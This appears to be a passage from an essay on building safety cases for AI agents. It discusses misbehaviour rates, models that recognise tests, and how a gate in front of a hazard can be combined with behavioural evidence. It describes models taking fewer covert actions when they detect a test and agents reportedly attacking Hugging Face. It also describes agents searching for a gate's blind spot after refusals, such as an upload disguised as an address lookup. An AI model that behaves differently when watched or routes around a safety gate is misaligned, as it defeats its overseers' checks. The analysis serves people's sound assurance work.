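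These results are encouraging, and they show that a model's rate of bad behaviour varies with the conditions. A safety case has to state the rate for a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and type of task. The difficulty and length of the task also matter, as they did for the agents on OpenAI's message board. An agent that behaves well on a short, easy task may behave worse after ten hours on an impossible one.

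A 100-fold reduction may also leave a considerable risk. If the original rate were one run in ten, the new rate would be one in 1,000. A company that launched 20,000 such runs could then expect about 20 attempts, and it would need about 3,000 runs without an attempt to support the lower rate with 95% confidence. The claim would also cover only runs in which the instructions stayed in place and the agent followed them, so it would not extend to an attacker planting contrary instructions in a document.

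### Models that recognise tests

A test is itself a setting, and models can often detect it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models by training a simple classifier on their internal activity. In all six, given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A classifier that can tell test questions from ordinary requests using a model's internal states shows that the model contains information about testing, but not that the model acts on it. The classifier may partly be detecting differences in format, since test questions often look unlike ordinary requests. Behavioural evidence is more worrying. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly that they were in a test, and more when researchers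 removed that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. A company that runs 3,000 tests without a failure has only about 300 useful observations. The upper bound on the model's rate of misbehaviour in actual use is therefore about one in 100, ten times higher than if all 3,000 observations were useful. If the model recognises every test, passing them provides no evidence about actual use, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

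Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use. According to OpenAI, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for solutions to a test, a motive they might not have had in an ordinary job. A developer who knows only that a model recognises tests therefore cannot tell which way the results are biased, and cannot correct them by adding a fixed allowance. In an assurance case, the model's awareness of being tested is an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use.

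One common check is to count how often a model mentions that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this count in safety tests and ordinary traffic. A much higher count in the safety tests would suggest that they looked artificial. For Beam, a language model, the counts were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. But the report acknowledges that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, so a low count is only weak reassurance.

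Developers can get better evidence by building tests from real jobs, with real tools and files, and by checking samples of the model's work after release. With records of actual use, developers don't have to infer from tests how the model behaves in use, but collecting those records exposes real users to the risk. For a dangerous action, it makes sense to start collecting them with the gate switched on.

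### Combining the two kinds of evidence

When a gate stands between a component and a hazard, structural and behavioural evidence can support one claim together:

harm rate = rate of dangerous requests × chance that the gate passes one.

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests a day and one of them is dangerous. If the gate passes one dangerous request in 1,000, we would expect harm about once in 1,000 days. Without the gate, the agents could make only one dangerous request in ten million to reach the same rate, and testing for this would take about 30 million clean trials. With the gate, the company needs about 30,000 clean trials of the agents and 3,000 of the gate. Each result has 95% confidence, so the company can be at least 90% confident that both are right. Because the company needs far fewer trials, even a modest gate is worth having around a component that behaves fairly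 well.

The saving depends on testing the gate with the mix of dangerous requests it will receive in use. Zhao and colleagues define a network's probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs, with each failure weighted by how often its input occurs. A gate's chance of passing a dangerous request is likewise an average, weighted by how often the agents make each such request.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous request, and the gate stops every kind except one, an upload disguised as an internet address lookup. Testers who try every kind equally often will correctly find that the gate passes one request in 1,000. But an agent that has discovered the disguised upload will send only that kind, and all its requests will pass. If agents make one dangerous request a day, harm then occurs every day instead of once in 1,000 days, although neither the gate nor the number of dangerous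 requests has changed.

An agent can find the gate's blind spot without planning to. If it tries a different method after each refusal, it will eventually reach one that works. Training can have the same effect. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks earns more from requests that pass than from requests the gate stops, so further training shifts its requests towards the blind spot.

Before multiplying the two figures, a developer needs to know what the agent does after a refusal. If it stops, or asks a person for permission, the average is a reasonable estimate for accidental mistakes. If it looks for a way around the refusal, the developer should assume that the gate will pass the request, unless there is a proof that covers every request the agent could make. The harm rate is then the rate at which the agent tries, so the developer needs evidence of that rate from tests that the agent did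 not recognise as tests.
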